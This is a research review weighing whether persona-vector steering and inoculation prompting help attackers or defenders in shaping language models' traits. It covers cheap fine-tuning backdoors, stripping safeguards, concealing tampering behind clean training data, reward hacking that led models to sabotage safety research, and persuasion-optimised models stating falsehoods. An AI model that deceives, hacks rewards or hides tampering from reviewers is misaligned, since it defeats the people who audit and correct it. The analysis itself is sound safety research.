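Developers often restrain fine-tuning by penalising large weights or training only a small set of added weights, but these methods didn't help much. In the larger Qwen model, varying these settings changed the slopes for unsafe behaviour by at most 0.13. They could make a model learn less overall, but did little to stop what it learned from spreading. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe answers but made no difference to sycophancy. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.37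 with this method, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues see training only the last layers as a way for developers to limit the harm from flawed data.

Bad behavior can also spread beyond what an attacker intended, which makes it easier to catch. Someone who wants a model that only writes insecure code may end up with one that also praises tyranny, which testers are much more likely to notice. Steering a model with vectors has side effects too. Li and Kasneci found that even harmless vectors weakened their models' refusal of harmful requests. So far there is little reason to think that vectors would give an attacker fewer side effects.

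### The cost of an ordinary attack

Ordinary fine-tuning appears to be cheap already, so the newer methods would save a bad actor little money. Digital Trends, a technology news site, reported in July 2026 on a demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open model to break a coding convention even when a user told it not to. That met little resistance, so she then trained the model to write code that would let an intruder run commands on someone else's machine. She needed only a handful of bad examples, under 100 dollars and about an hour.

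The report, which relies on an earlier article in The Register, says that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. It gives no success rates, and it calls the result a backdoor without mentioning a trigger. Writing insecure code is also different from having a dishonest character, although Betley and colleagues' work suggests that one can lead to the other. The demonstration is still strong evidence about cost, because one person with relevant skills could pay for it out of pocket.

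Removing a good disposition from an open model seems no harder than adding a bad one. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 of the most popular open models and found that tampering could defeat the safeguards of every one (University of Waterloo, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’*, 2026).

Extracting a persona vector is also cheap, since it takes a few hundred answers and no training. But existing attacks already cost so little that a cheaper one doesn't attract many new attackers.

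### Dishonesty as a by-product of persuasion

Bad examples are one ordinary way to make a model less honest. Another is to optimise it for something that conflicts with honesty, such as changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the later ratings with those of people who had not talked to a persuasive model.

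In one of several attempts to increase persuasion, the group trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model produced at least a dozen possible replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest. Across a small and a large Llama model, this added 2.3 percentage points to the shift in opinion. The small Llama, which runs on a good laptop, went from shifting opinion by about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o.

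The model's persuasiveness also depended on its instructions. The researchers tried eight, and the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply asked to be persuasive, and did better than storytelling or appeals to the user's moral values. Under this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

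Many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims with the help of language models and professional fact-checkers, and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Nobody had asked for falsehoods, but the system selected for replies that changed minds and did not penalise false claims, and replies full of apparent evidence changed minds best. An executive could approve such a project as a way to make the product more convincing, without mentioning honesty. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the change in opinion remained a month later.

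This supports the sceptics less directly than it seems to. The models were following instructions to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would mislead somebody who asked a neutral question. The reward model only chose among replies and, like run-time steering, left the persuading model's weights unchanged. When the researchers changed the weights by fine-tuning the Llama models on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the gain was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

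A comparison between two releases of GPT-4o is more telling. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size and differed in OpenAI's further training. That gain is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining. It came from routine work on a commercial product, and nobody outside the company can see which part of that work was responsible.

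### What steering can and can't do

The evidence on steering itself is mixed. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared it with the simplest alternative, which is to tell the model in words what character to adopt. (This is the study cited earlier under its other title, *What Can We Actually Steer?*) They extracted vectors for 50 behaviours from Llama 3.1 8B, applied each at a single layer, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. For four of their five categories, the average scores were:

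| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception, flattery, power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types | Pirate, vegan campaigner | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth category, style changes such as double spacing or capital letters, varied too much to summarise in one number. Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A vector can shift how a model tends to speak, but playing Marie Curie also requires facts about her life, and adding a direction to the activations doesn't supply them.

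Steering works on dispositions, which include dishonesty and cruelty, but even for these it beat a written instruction by only about two points on average. Anyone able to steer a company's chatbot at run time could almost certainly also write its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On these figures, steering would add little to what a bad actor could do with a written instruction.

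Hallucination was a large exception to the average, with steering scoring more than 60 points higher than prompting. Steering also did better on power-seeking and sycophancy, so it must have done worse than prompting on some of the other traits in the group, and its score for psychopathy did fall below the Llama baseline. A plausible reason for the hallucination result is that a model told to invent facts may treat the request as a game and invent them obviously, or may not know how to comply, whereas a vector can shift it toward confident invention without any instruction. Stating inventions as fact is one of the main ways a model can mislead its users, so this result is the best evidence that activation methods offer an attacker something that prompting doesn't.

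However, as the researchers increased the strength of the steering, the quality of the answers fell steadily, and the target behaviour became more pronounced only up to a point before fading. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. They scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. A chatbot that often strays off the subject won't deceive many people for long.

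Those averages probably understate how well steering would work in skilled hands, because they seem to include steering strengths that nobody would choose for a real product. Tang and colleagues mostly kept their answers coherent, although they were steering away from bad traits, not toward them. The study behind the averages also steered only one small model at one layer, and it is inconsistent about which Llama model supplied the prompting baseline, so a two-point difference is weak evidence either way.

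Bas and Novak warn, based on their results, that an attacker with access to a model's activations can undo its safety training by simple arithmetic, without retraining it. This is a reasonable warning for companies that let customers alter activations, or might do so in future. It is less of a worry where the attacker also has the weights, because the attacker could also retrain the model quickly, and that change would be saved in the model file.

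### The absence of known incidents

As of May 2026, Moskvoretskii and colleagues knew of no public report of a large-scale incident traced to persona vectors. They added that smaller companies with less rigorous testing are more likely to rent a model from a larger developer and so have no access to its activations. Steering at run time also can't put a corrupted file into circulation, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

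A badly shaped character has caused harm without any such technique. To illustrate the stakes, the same researchers cite press reports of suicides associated with a flattering version of ChatGPT available earlier in 2025. OpenAI had produced that version through ordinary training and updates. If a company can make its chatbot dangerously sycophantic by accident, someone there could presumably do it on purpose with the same tools.

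The lack of incidents is still only weak evidence. Chen and colleagues had introduced persona vectors less than a year before, and outsiders can't see whether a company adds anything to its model's activations. The public would learn of an incident only if the behaviour were conspicuous enough to prompt an investigation and someone inside the company then disclosed the cause. Subtle tampering, the most worrying kind, would probably meet neither condition.

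### The reply that the gain is concealment

The point about weights applies only to steering at run time. If someone adds a vector during training, as in preventative steering, its effect ends up in the finished file, and everyone who copies the file gets it.

Such an attacker still wouldn't gain much control over what the model does, since bad examples can already produce flattery, fabrication and malice. The advantage would be that the tampering is harder to detect. A colleague reading the training data can notice a flattering answer or a piece of sabotaged code and ask who put it there. A vector could change what a model learns from data that contains nothing objectionable, so someone who checked only the dataset would find nothing wrong. Grant and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they produced an evil persona from ordinary text, although their model became barely coherent.

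A written instruction is harder to disguise than a persona vector because people can read it. Nobody can tell by looking at a vector's several thousand numbers whether they represent honesty or its opposite. This weakens the argument from the comparison with prompting above, which measured only how strongly each method brought out a behaviour.

Sceptics can answer part of this argument well, because other methods can also leave clean data. Mukherjee and colleagues cite experiments on "subliminal learning", in which Alex Cloud and colleagues passed a trait from one model to another through sequences of numbers that the first model had written. A reviewer would see only numbers. In the cheese experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues, two models had the same fine-tuning examples but very different political leanings. An insider could also replace the finished weights with a corrupted version without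 touching the official dataset.

An attacker who uses a vector avoids checks on the training data but still faces other checks. Someone has to write the code that adds the vector, and a company that reviews every change to its training software might catch that code. The finished model would also have to pass tests of its behaviour, which apply however the behaviour arose, and an inspection of its weights might reveal the alteration.

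These methods seem to help an attacker most when the goal is to keep a model from learning a good trait such as honesty. With ordinary methods, the attacker has to remove or dilute the examples that teach honesty, and a reviewer who expects thousands of honest answers may notice that they are missing. Reverse inoculation would leave those examples in place, so the training record would look like a sincere effort to teach honesty, while the vector kept the model from learning much of it. If this works on a trait as broad as honesty, it would be useful to an attacker even if every other use of these methods only duplicated what fine-tuning can do.

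How useful clean training data would be to a bad actor depends on who checks it. Someone who alters an open model and uploads it under an invented name rarely has to show anyone the data, so clean data would not help, and an hour of ordinary fine-tuning would be enough. Clean data would be more useful to an employee whose colleagues read the examples before each training run, or to a company that offers its dataset to an outside auditor as proof of good faith.

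## The view that these methods help defenders more than attackers

Most bad traits get into models by accident, when developers train on flawed examples and the models learn the flaws. Someone who wants a dishonest model can already make one with ordinary fine-tuning. But until recently, developers had few easy ways to teach a model what was useful in a flawed dataset without also teaching it the flaws. On this view, preventative steering and inoculation prompting therefore help defenders more than attackers.

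### Learning from flawed examples

Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting and published it in October 2025. Wichers and colleagues tested it on four kinds of flawed data: the cheating programs, flattering arithmetic answers and abusive debating replies described earlier, and restaurant reviews that Llama 3 8B Instruct had to rate from 0 to 4. They chose the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 2 or less. A model can do well on such data by checking only for ambiance, but it then does badly on reviews with the opposite pattern. Stating the pattern in the training prompts helped a great deal, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy.

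In the programming experiment, every training solution was an example of cheating, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the finished model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently learned from these examples to write valid Python and follow instructions, without learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as a request to avoid another programming language, gave far less protection against learning to cheat, so the benefit doesn't come merely from changing the prompt after training.

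Prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly usually protect against it better. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how often each candidate prompt made the model misbehave. The correlation between this rate and how well the prompt worked as an inoculation was 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.57 for cheating by a model called Mixtral, 0.69 for abuse and 0.90 for the reviews, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This fits the explanation that training doesn't have to teach a behaviour that the prompt already produces. Developers can also use this measurement to choose a promising prompt without fine-tuning a model for each candidate.

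The rule has exceptions. None of the prompts made the base version of Qwen2-7B cheat before fine-tuning, yet some protected it well. In the sycophancy experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Inoculation also made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

Wichers and colleagues had to know in advance which behaviour they wanted to prevent, but Tan and colleagues showed that a general suspicion can be enough. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that each cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that gamed the task, and answers that expressed only eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the same sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in all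 three cases. In their explanation, the model treats all these answers as malicious, even the eccentric ones, and the added sentence accounts for the malice.

The inoculated models still learned the narrow habits in their examples, including writing insecure code. A developer who trained on bad code by mistake would therefore have a model that still writes insecure code but no longer shows the more obvious symptoms. A saboteur might prefer that result, since testers would have less to notice.

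### Blocking a planted backdoor

Inoculation can also work against deliberate tampering. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 12,000 programming examples, half with insecure code and a special string in the request, and half with secure code and no string. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data produced a model that gave misaligned answers when the string was present. The researchers then trained with a system prompt that described a model as malicious only when a request contained an unusual token. This greatly weakened the backdoor, even though the prompt neither named the string nor identified the poisoned examples. A vaguer prompt, which linked an unusual token to unusual behaviour without calling it malicious, also worked. Prompts that mentioned evil or unusual behaviour but no trigger weakened the backdoor much less.

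This method could help a developer whose outside supplier has poisoned some of the training examples, because the developer doesn't have to find them. But the developer has to suspect a backdoor and describe it roughly correctly. The trigger in the sleeper-agent experiment was a year, which isn't an unusual token, and Tan and colleagues didn't report testing that kind of trigger. The method also doesn't help someone who receives a finished model that already contains the backdoor.

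### Learning new facts without inventing others

Wichers and colleagues describe preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting that changes activations instead of prompts, but measurements by Grant and colleagues suggest that the two methods work differently. The researchers who introduced persona vectors tested preventative steering on the common problem that fine-tuning a model on new facts may also teach it to state things it has no grounds for. A new fact looks much like an invented one to the model, because nothing in its earlier training supports either.

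The group collected 1,000 facts that postdated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training data and turned each into 20 short conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model answered about 6 percent of questions about these facts correctly, presumably by inference from older knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93 percent but also made the model hallucinate more. The researchers then compared two ways of returning hallucination to its original level. Steering the finished model away from hallucination at run time cut its accuracy on the new facts to 37 percent and substantially lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Preventative steering left accuracy on the new facts at 79 percent and largely preserved the general knowledge score.

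So preventative steering worked much better than the other method, but the model learned roughly a seventh fewer new facts than it would have without it. These tests also didn't cover refusal of harmful requests, which a hallucination vector had affected in Tang and colleagues' training experiments.

The group also tried preventative steering while fine-tuning a model on sound medical answers, which don't teach bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from normal levels to about zero, with almost no loss of general knowledge. A developer could therefore use the method as a precaution, without proving that the data is flawed. But the result also shows that the method can weaken a trait the model had before fine-tuning, which is a concern when the trait is a good one.

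### Use in commercial training

At least one large developer has used inoculation in production training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues described its use in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. They studied reward hacking, where a model earns the score by exploiting a fault in the grading instead of doing the task. Models that learned to reward hack began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, and some tried to sabotage safety research. Riché and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent.

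This is the best evidence that the method is useful outside small experiments, though it comes from the company that trained the models. Reinforcement learning also adds a risk. Fine-tuning uses fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, and Riché and colleagues note that a prompt permitting hacks can lead it to try more of them.

### Suppressed traits that come back

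A trait that disappears from ordinary tests may still be in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with the sentence about a malicious, evil assistant in every training prompt. The models seemed well aligned without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when the researchers told them to be truth-seeking, or direct and honest. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. A company that inoculated its chatbot and then told it to be honest could bring back the behaviour it had tried to suppress.

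In another experiment, researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. After normal fine-tuning, models asked for their name in that format said "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. An inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters reduced this to 1 percent or less in seven of ten models. But when the researchers put the prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent, far higher than in models that were never inoculated.

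Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt also brought back the Hitler persona, as did an instruction never to play unexpected characters. The results were erratic. When told to be funny in role-play, some copies of the model never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 percent of the time. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every copy, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

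These experiments differ from Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these two differences matter by training models to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers it had written itself, only the exact inoculation prompt brought out wider misalignment, in about 12 percent of answers. When it learned from another model's wrong answers, the figure was about 22 percent. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Neither change removed the problem, and Qwen3-32B benefited little from learning from its own answers.

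Two other common remedies have the same fault. When the group mixed insecure code with four times as many good chat examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked better, though the rate under the same system prompt was still 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate without it. A developer who gave up inoculation for one of these remedies would still face hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues consider all three potentially worthwhile, as long as developers don't take a clean result on standard tests as proof that the trait is gone.

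Inoculation adapters address part of this problem because the developer discards the adapter before release, leaving no training prompt for a later prompt to resemble. Riché and colleagues examined three cases in which inoculation prompts had left unintended backdoors. They tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its key words or concerned the same subject, and found no new backdoors in models trained with the plain adapter. An automated auditor then searched for questions that would produce misalignment in long conversations with several models. The questions it found produced no more misalignment in the models trained with adapters than in the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence because the auditor could have missed a trigger.

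The adapters also prevented learning that prompts couldn't. They stopped a model from learning to write a cipher it had been unable to write before, and from learning to produce hate speech it refused to write on request.

Across nine experiments, however, the plain adapter suppressed bad traits strongly but preserved good traits less well than inoculation prompts did. Riché and colleagues built two versions that adjust the adapter's strength during training. Both preserved more of the good traits, but some weak backdoors returned with one version and clearer ones with the other. The averages are also uncertain enough that the advantage over older methods could be small, and the researchers say adapters are "not a complete safeguard".

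### Making good traits harder to remove

A developer can also try to strengthen good traits so that later tampering does less harm. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI. The researchers used a language model to help write realistic conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in fields such as medicine, law and business. They used these conversations for 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded answers that showed the traits. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations.

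The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all the tests rose by 9.1 percentage points. Three tests showed a statistically significant decline. The gains spread well beyond the subjects of the conversations. Training only on health conversations also made the model cheat less on programming tasks and deceive less in its written reasoning. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gain, so the improvement came from rewarding the traits, not merely from adding the conversations.

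The researchers then started conversations with a prompt that told each model to act as a careless and misleading medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both responded about equally well to a prompt that asked for careful medical advice. The training had therefore made the model harder to steer toward harm without making it generally unresponsive to prompts.

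In a tougher test, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After training on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

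The model trained on good traits resisted the spread of bad behaviour well, but resisted the bad medical advice itself much less. Someone who fine-tuned it directly toward dishonesty might therefore still succeed. The resulting model could even be harder to catch, because it would show fewer signs of trouble outside the area the attacker targeted.

The comparison in this test was also weaker than in the others, because one model had been through reinforcement learning and the other hadn't. The benefit may therefore have come from extensive training of any kind. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary. If extensive training does lock in a model's character, an insider could presumably use it to lock in a bad one.

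The results still count against the idea that a better-aligned model is easier to turn bad. Ordinary users were affected only slightly, since the model refused 2.7 percent of everyday requests and the comparison model refused 1.5 percent.

### Repairing a dishonest model with an honesty vector

If prevention fails, a defender can steer a dishonest model back toward honesty while it runs. In July 2026, researchers reported doing this with Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those in most steering experiments. They recorded its activations while it gave honest and dishonest answers in 50 scenarios, then used a program to find a direction that separated the two sets of activations and a boundary between them.

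Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every word, which damages answers that were already honest. The group instead changed an activation only if it lay on the dishonest side of the boundary. In one version, they reflected it to the other side. If p is the activation's position along the honesty direction and m is the boundary, full reflection gives

p′ = 2m − p when p is less than m

and leaves p unchanged otherwise. With a boundary at 0, a strongly dishonest activation at −3 moves to 3 and a borderline one at −0.1 moves only to 0.1, while an honest one at 2 stays where it is. A second version moves every activation on the dishonest side to a fixed target on the honest side.

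On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the fixed-target version raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 to 81.2 percent, and reflection raised it to 75.5 percent. Copies of the model also played Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors must deceive the other players. Steering only the impostors toward honesty reduced their share of wins from 51 percent to 5 percent with the fixed target and to 20 percent with reflection.

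Both methods raised Llama's honesty scores but made its answers to everyday requests worse. In a comparison with the unsteered model, where 50 percent would mean equal quality, Llama won only about 9 percent of the time with the fixed target and about 42 percent with reflection. Reflection therefore looks like the more practical repair, even though it restored less honesty.

The result most relevant to tampering comes from a copy of Llama that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, with its MASK score falling from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. A vector taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4 percent with the fixed target and 74.6 percent with reflection, so the fine-tuning hadn't moved the honesty direction far enough to make the vector useless. A defender who keeps a trusted early copy might therefore be able to repair later versions without knowing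 what went wrong with them.

But steering only reduced the model's rate of misaligned answers from about 41 percent to between 21 and 24 percent, so restoring honesty evidently didn't restore the rest of its character. Like any run-time steering, it also didn't fix the weights themselves. The researchers estimated a chance of about 60 percent that such vectors survive realistic amounts of fine-tuning, and about 40 percent that the steering could run all the time without adjustment for each use.

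### Corrupted examples behind a steering vector

All of these uses of a vector depend on the examples it was computed from. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* tests the effect of errors in those examples. The researchers computed vectors for six behaviours, including power-seeking and resistance to correction, using 800 pairs of answers for each. They then replaced part of each set with random text, swapped the labels on some pairs, or inserted pairs that illustrated a different behaviour.

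Because a persona vector is a difference between two averages, simple arithmetic shows what each kind of corruption does. If a fraction q of the pairs comes from another source with its own difference w, the result is

v′ = (1 − q)v + qw

For the earlier vector v = (1, 4, 0), swapping the labels on 20 percent of the pairs makes w equal to −v and gives (0.6, 2.4, 0). This vector is shorter but points the same way, so a developer can compensate by steering more strongly. If 30 percent of the pairs instead illustrate a different behaviour with w = (0, 0, 5), the result is (0.7, 2.8, 1.5), which also steers toward that behaviour.

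In the experiments, most kinds of corruption did little harm to the steering vectors until they affected more than 10 or 20 percent of the data, and random text did little harm even beyond that. Inserting pairs for another behaviour was the most dangerous kind of corruption, because steering could then produce that behaviour while the intended effect stayed largely intact. A developer who checked only for the intended effect might not notice. A general-knowledge test wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since scores barely changed. In two larger models, however, the inserted behaviour sometimes did not appear.

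Someone who supplies examples could therefore influence a steering vector without access to the software that applies it. The study tested only run-time steering. If a developer used a corrupted vector for preventative steering, the training would presumably suppress the wrong mixture of traits.

The best defence tested replaced the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre. It removed most of the damage from random text, swapped labels and inserted behaviours that pointed in roughly the opposite direction to the intended one. It was less reliable when the intended and inserted behaviours were similar. When wealth-seeking was the intended behaviour and power-seeking the inserted one, it treated genuine examples as bad ones and made the vector worse. Using ten times as many examples didn't solve the problem. People could read a set of 800 pairs in full,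 which is rarely possible with training data, but they might see nothing wrong with a few hundred examples of power-seeking in a set about wealth.

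## Whether a model can be kept from learning honesty or ethics

Reverse inoculation is meant to keep a model from learning much honesty from the honest examples in its training data, without removing those examples. How much it adds to the danger depends first on whether it would work.

### Why the method could work on a good trait

The arithmetic of preventative steering is the same for every trait. Suppose honesty were a single number, the training examples had a value of 10, and the model started at 4. Ordinary training would raise the model to 10. If the developer adds a vector worth 8 during training, the total is 12, so training lowers the model's own value from 4 to 2 to bring the total down to 10. When the developer removes the vector, the model is left at 2, which makes it less honest than it was before it trained on honest examples.

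If training continues until the total fits the examples, then

value that remains = value the examples call for − value the vector supplies

A vector that supplied 3 would let the model rise to 7, and one that supplied 6 would leave it at 4. The starting value doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that began at 9 would also end at 2.

Real traits are not single numbers, but experiments by Grant and colleagues support this picture surprisingly well. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be evil, which gave it an evil score of 91.7 out of 100, and left another copy at 0. They then trained both on evil examples while adding the evil vector at various strengths. At each strength they tried on both copies, the vector lowered the two final scores by amounts that differed by at most 2.8 points. The final score depended on the strength of the vector and hardly at all on the starting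 score.

The loss follows the same pattern. Increasing the strength ε a little moves every activation a little way along the vector v, so the total loss L changes at the rate

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

where hₜ is the activation at word t. Training pushes activations against the gradient ∂L/∂hₜ. The loss therefore falls for as long as training would, on balance, push the activations toward the trait, and starts to rise where training would push them away from it.

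In the toy example, if the loss is the squared distance from 10, then before training it is 36 without a vector, 0 with a vector that supplies 6, and 4 with one that supplies 8. A vector that supplies 14 raises it to 64, and training then pushes the model's own value down to −4. Grant and colleagues checked the relationship for 44 combinations of vector, dataset and prompt, and found that the turning points of the loss and of the training signal coincided almost exactly. In their main experiment, the loss was lowest at less than half the strength they used for protection. The protective vector therefore raised the loss because it supplied more evil than was needed to fit the examples, and training pushed the model in the opposite direction.

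The pressure away from evil is also self-limiting. It shrank to less than a fifth of its initial size as the model adjusted, and the model's activations settled at a new position. Measured without the vector, the activations had moved 7.0 units away from evil, whereas ordinary training on the same examples moved them 5.7 units toward it.

However, that model still scored 33.3 for evil and gave clearly evil answers to about three questions in ten, even though it was further from evil along the vector than the original model. A single direction therefore doesn't capture the whole trait. If honesty is similar, a model that an attacker had pushed far toward dishonesty along a single direction could still tell the truth much of the time.

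### Six traits and four models

Grant and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on examples of six traits, with and without each method. Where they could, they set the vector and the prompts to interfere about equally with a harmless habit in the same data, so that the comparison would be fair. The scores for each trait were:

| Trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the vector | With the prompts |
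|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Sycophancy | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Pirate speech | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Capital letters | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimism | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 |

Both methods also blocked a seventh trait, speaking Spanish, almost completely. Styles were easy to block but broader dispositions were harder, which matters because honesty is a broad disposition.

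Of these traits, optimism is the most like honesty, because the model already had a good deal of it and most users would welcome it. Ordinary training on optimistic answers raised the optimism score by 11 points. With the vector in place, training on the same answers lowered the score to 10 points below its starting level, as in the toy example. The prompts roughly cancelled the gain but did not push the score below its starting level.

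This is the closest these experiments come to reverse inoculation, but the effect is modest. A model that scores 67.5 is still fairly cheerful. The vector also came from comparing optimistic answers with ordinary ones, not pessimistic ones, so less of it doesn't mean more pessimism. An honesty vector computed the same way would measure honesty against ordinary behaviour, so a model that lost it might become careless about the truth without becoming a liar.

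The researchers repeated the evil experiment on three other models, with the results shown in the next table. They chose each model's moderate strength using the test with the harmless habit. The last column shows the effect of using the same inoculation prompt for every example.

| Model | Ordinary training | Moderate vector | Strong vector | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 33.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
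| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 | 23.1 | 0.9 |

All four models scored close to 0 before training. In each one, the vector reversed the training signal, so that it pushed away from evil instead of toward it, and reduced the evil score. But the vector was much weaker on some models than on others, and the size of the reversal didn't predict how much the score fell. An attacker couldn't assume that a vector that suppressed honesty in one model would work equally well in another.

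These scores come from a single judge, GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B re-score 192,000 answers, it overturned none of the 5,005 clear differences they had found between models. However, its evil scores tended to be about 8 points higher, and were up to 32 points higher for some models in the middle of the scale. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the individual figures.

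### Reducing a trait the model already has

A finished assistant is usually fairly honest by the time somebody fine-tunes it. To make it less honest, an attacker would have to remove something it has learned, and one of the two methods is much better at this than the other.

When Grant and colleagues continued to train the evil copy of their model on evil examples, a vector cut its score by 9 to 88 points, depending on the vector's strength. Inoculation prompts never cut it by more than 1.6 points. The vector also lowered the score of a model that already talked like a pirate from 87.9 to 12.9, and that of a model that wrote in capitals from 97.8 to 25.1, while the prompts left these scores at 80.2 and 96.6. An especially optimistic model's score fell from 88.7 to 72.1 with the vector, again below the original model's score.

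Prompts worked somewhat better on a model with a milder evil trait. Its score fell from 34.3 to about 25 with one fixed prompt throughout, compared with 30 after further training without any prompt. The vector reduced it to 2.1. The researchers suggest that prompts work by making the examples less surprising. If so, prompts would have little effect once the model has learned the trait, whereas a vector would still put pressure on the model to change.

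This narrows the threat from outside suppliers, who can use prompts but not vectors. On this evidence, prompts would mainly stop a model from becoming more honest and would do little to an assistant that was already honest. A supplier would therefore have to act before the developer had taught the model most of its honesty. An insider who controls the training software wouldn't face that limit.

Training with a vector can reduce a trait even when the examples don't show it, as the earlier experiment with sound medical answers showed. Sycophancy and hallucination also fell to about zero when the model trained on medical answers it had written itself, which taught it almost nothing new. The toy example shows why this happens. A model's own answers match the value it already has, so if that value is 4 and a vector adds 8, training lowers the model's own value to −4 to keep the total at 4.

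An attacker might therefore not need honest examples to reduce honesty, and could try it during training on almost any subject. But sycophancy and hallucination started at low levels, so the experiment doesn't show that a vector could remove a strong trait this way.

### Forcing the training signal in one direction

Grant and colleagues showed that a model can learn a trait its training examples don't show. They trained a model on ordinary, harmless answers, but at every layer and every word, they reversed the training signal along the evil vector wherever it pointed away from evil. After a single pass through the answers, the model had an evil score of 97.7.

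The forced model, however, often made little sense, with a coherence score of 47.5. The same forcing did even more damage on evil examples, where coherence fell from 89.4 to 31.0. Ordinary training on evil examples made the model almost as evil with hardly any loss of coherence, so nobody who simply wanted an evil model would choose the forced version.

Forcing the signal *away* from a trait is closer to reverse inoculation, and it did less damage. It kept evil examples from making the model evil, and coherence fell only to 81.8. So at least for this trait, keeping a model from learning something was easier than forcing it to learn something its examples didn't contain. But when the researchers kept up the pressure for three passes through the data, the model produced only disconnected words. Preventative steering is more stable because its pressure fades as the model adjusts, but a vector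 many times stronger than normal also reduced the model to disconnected words.

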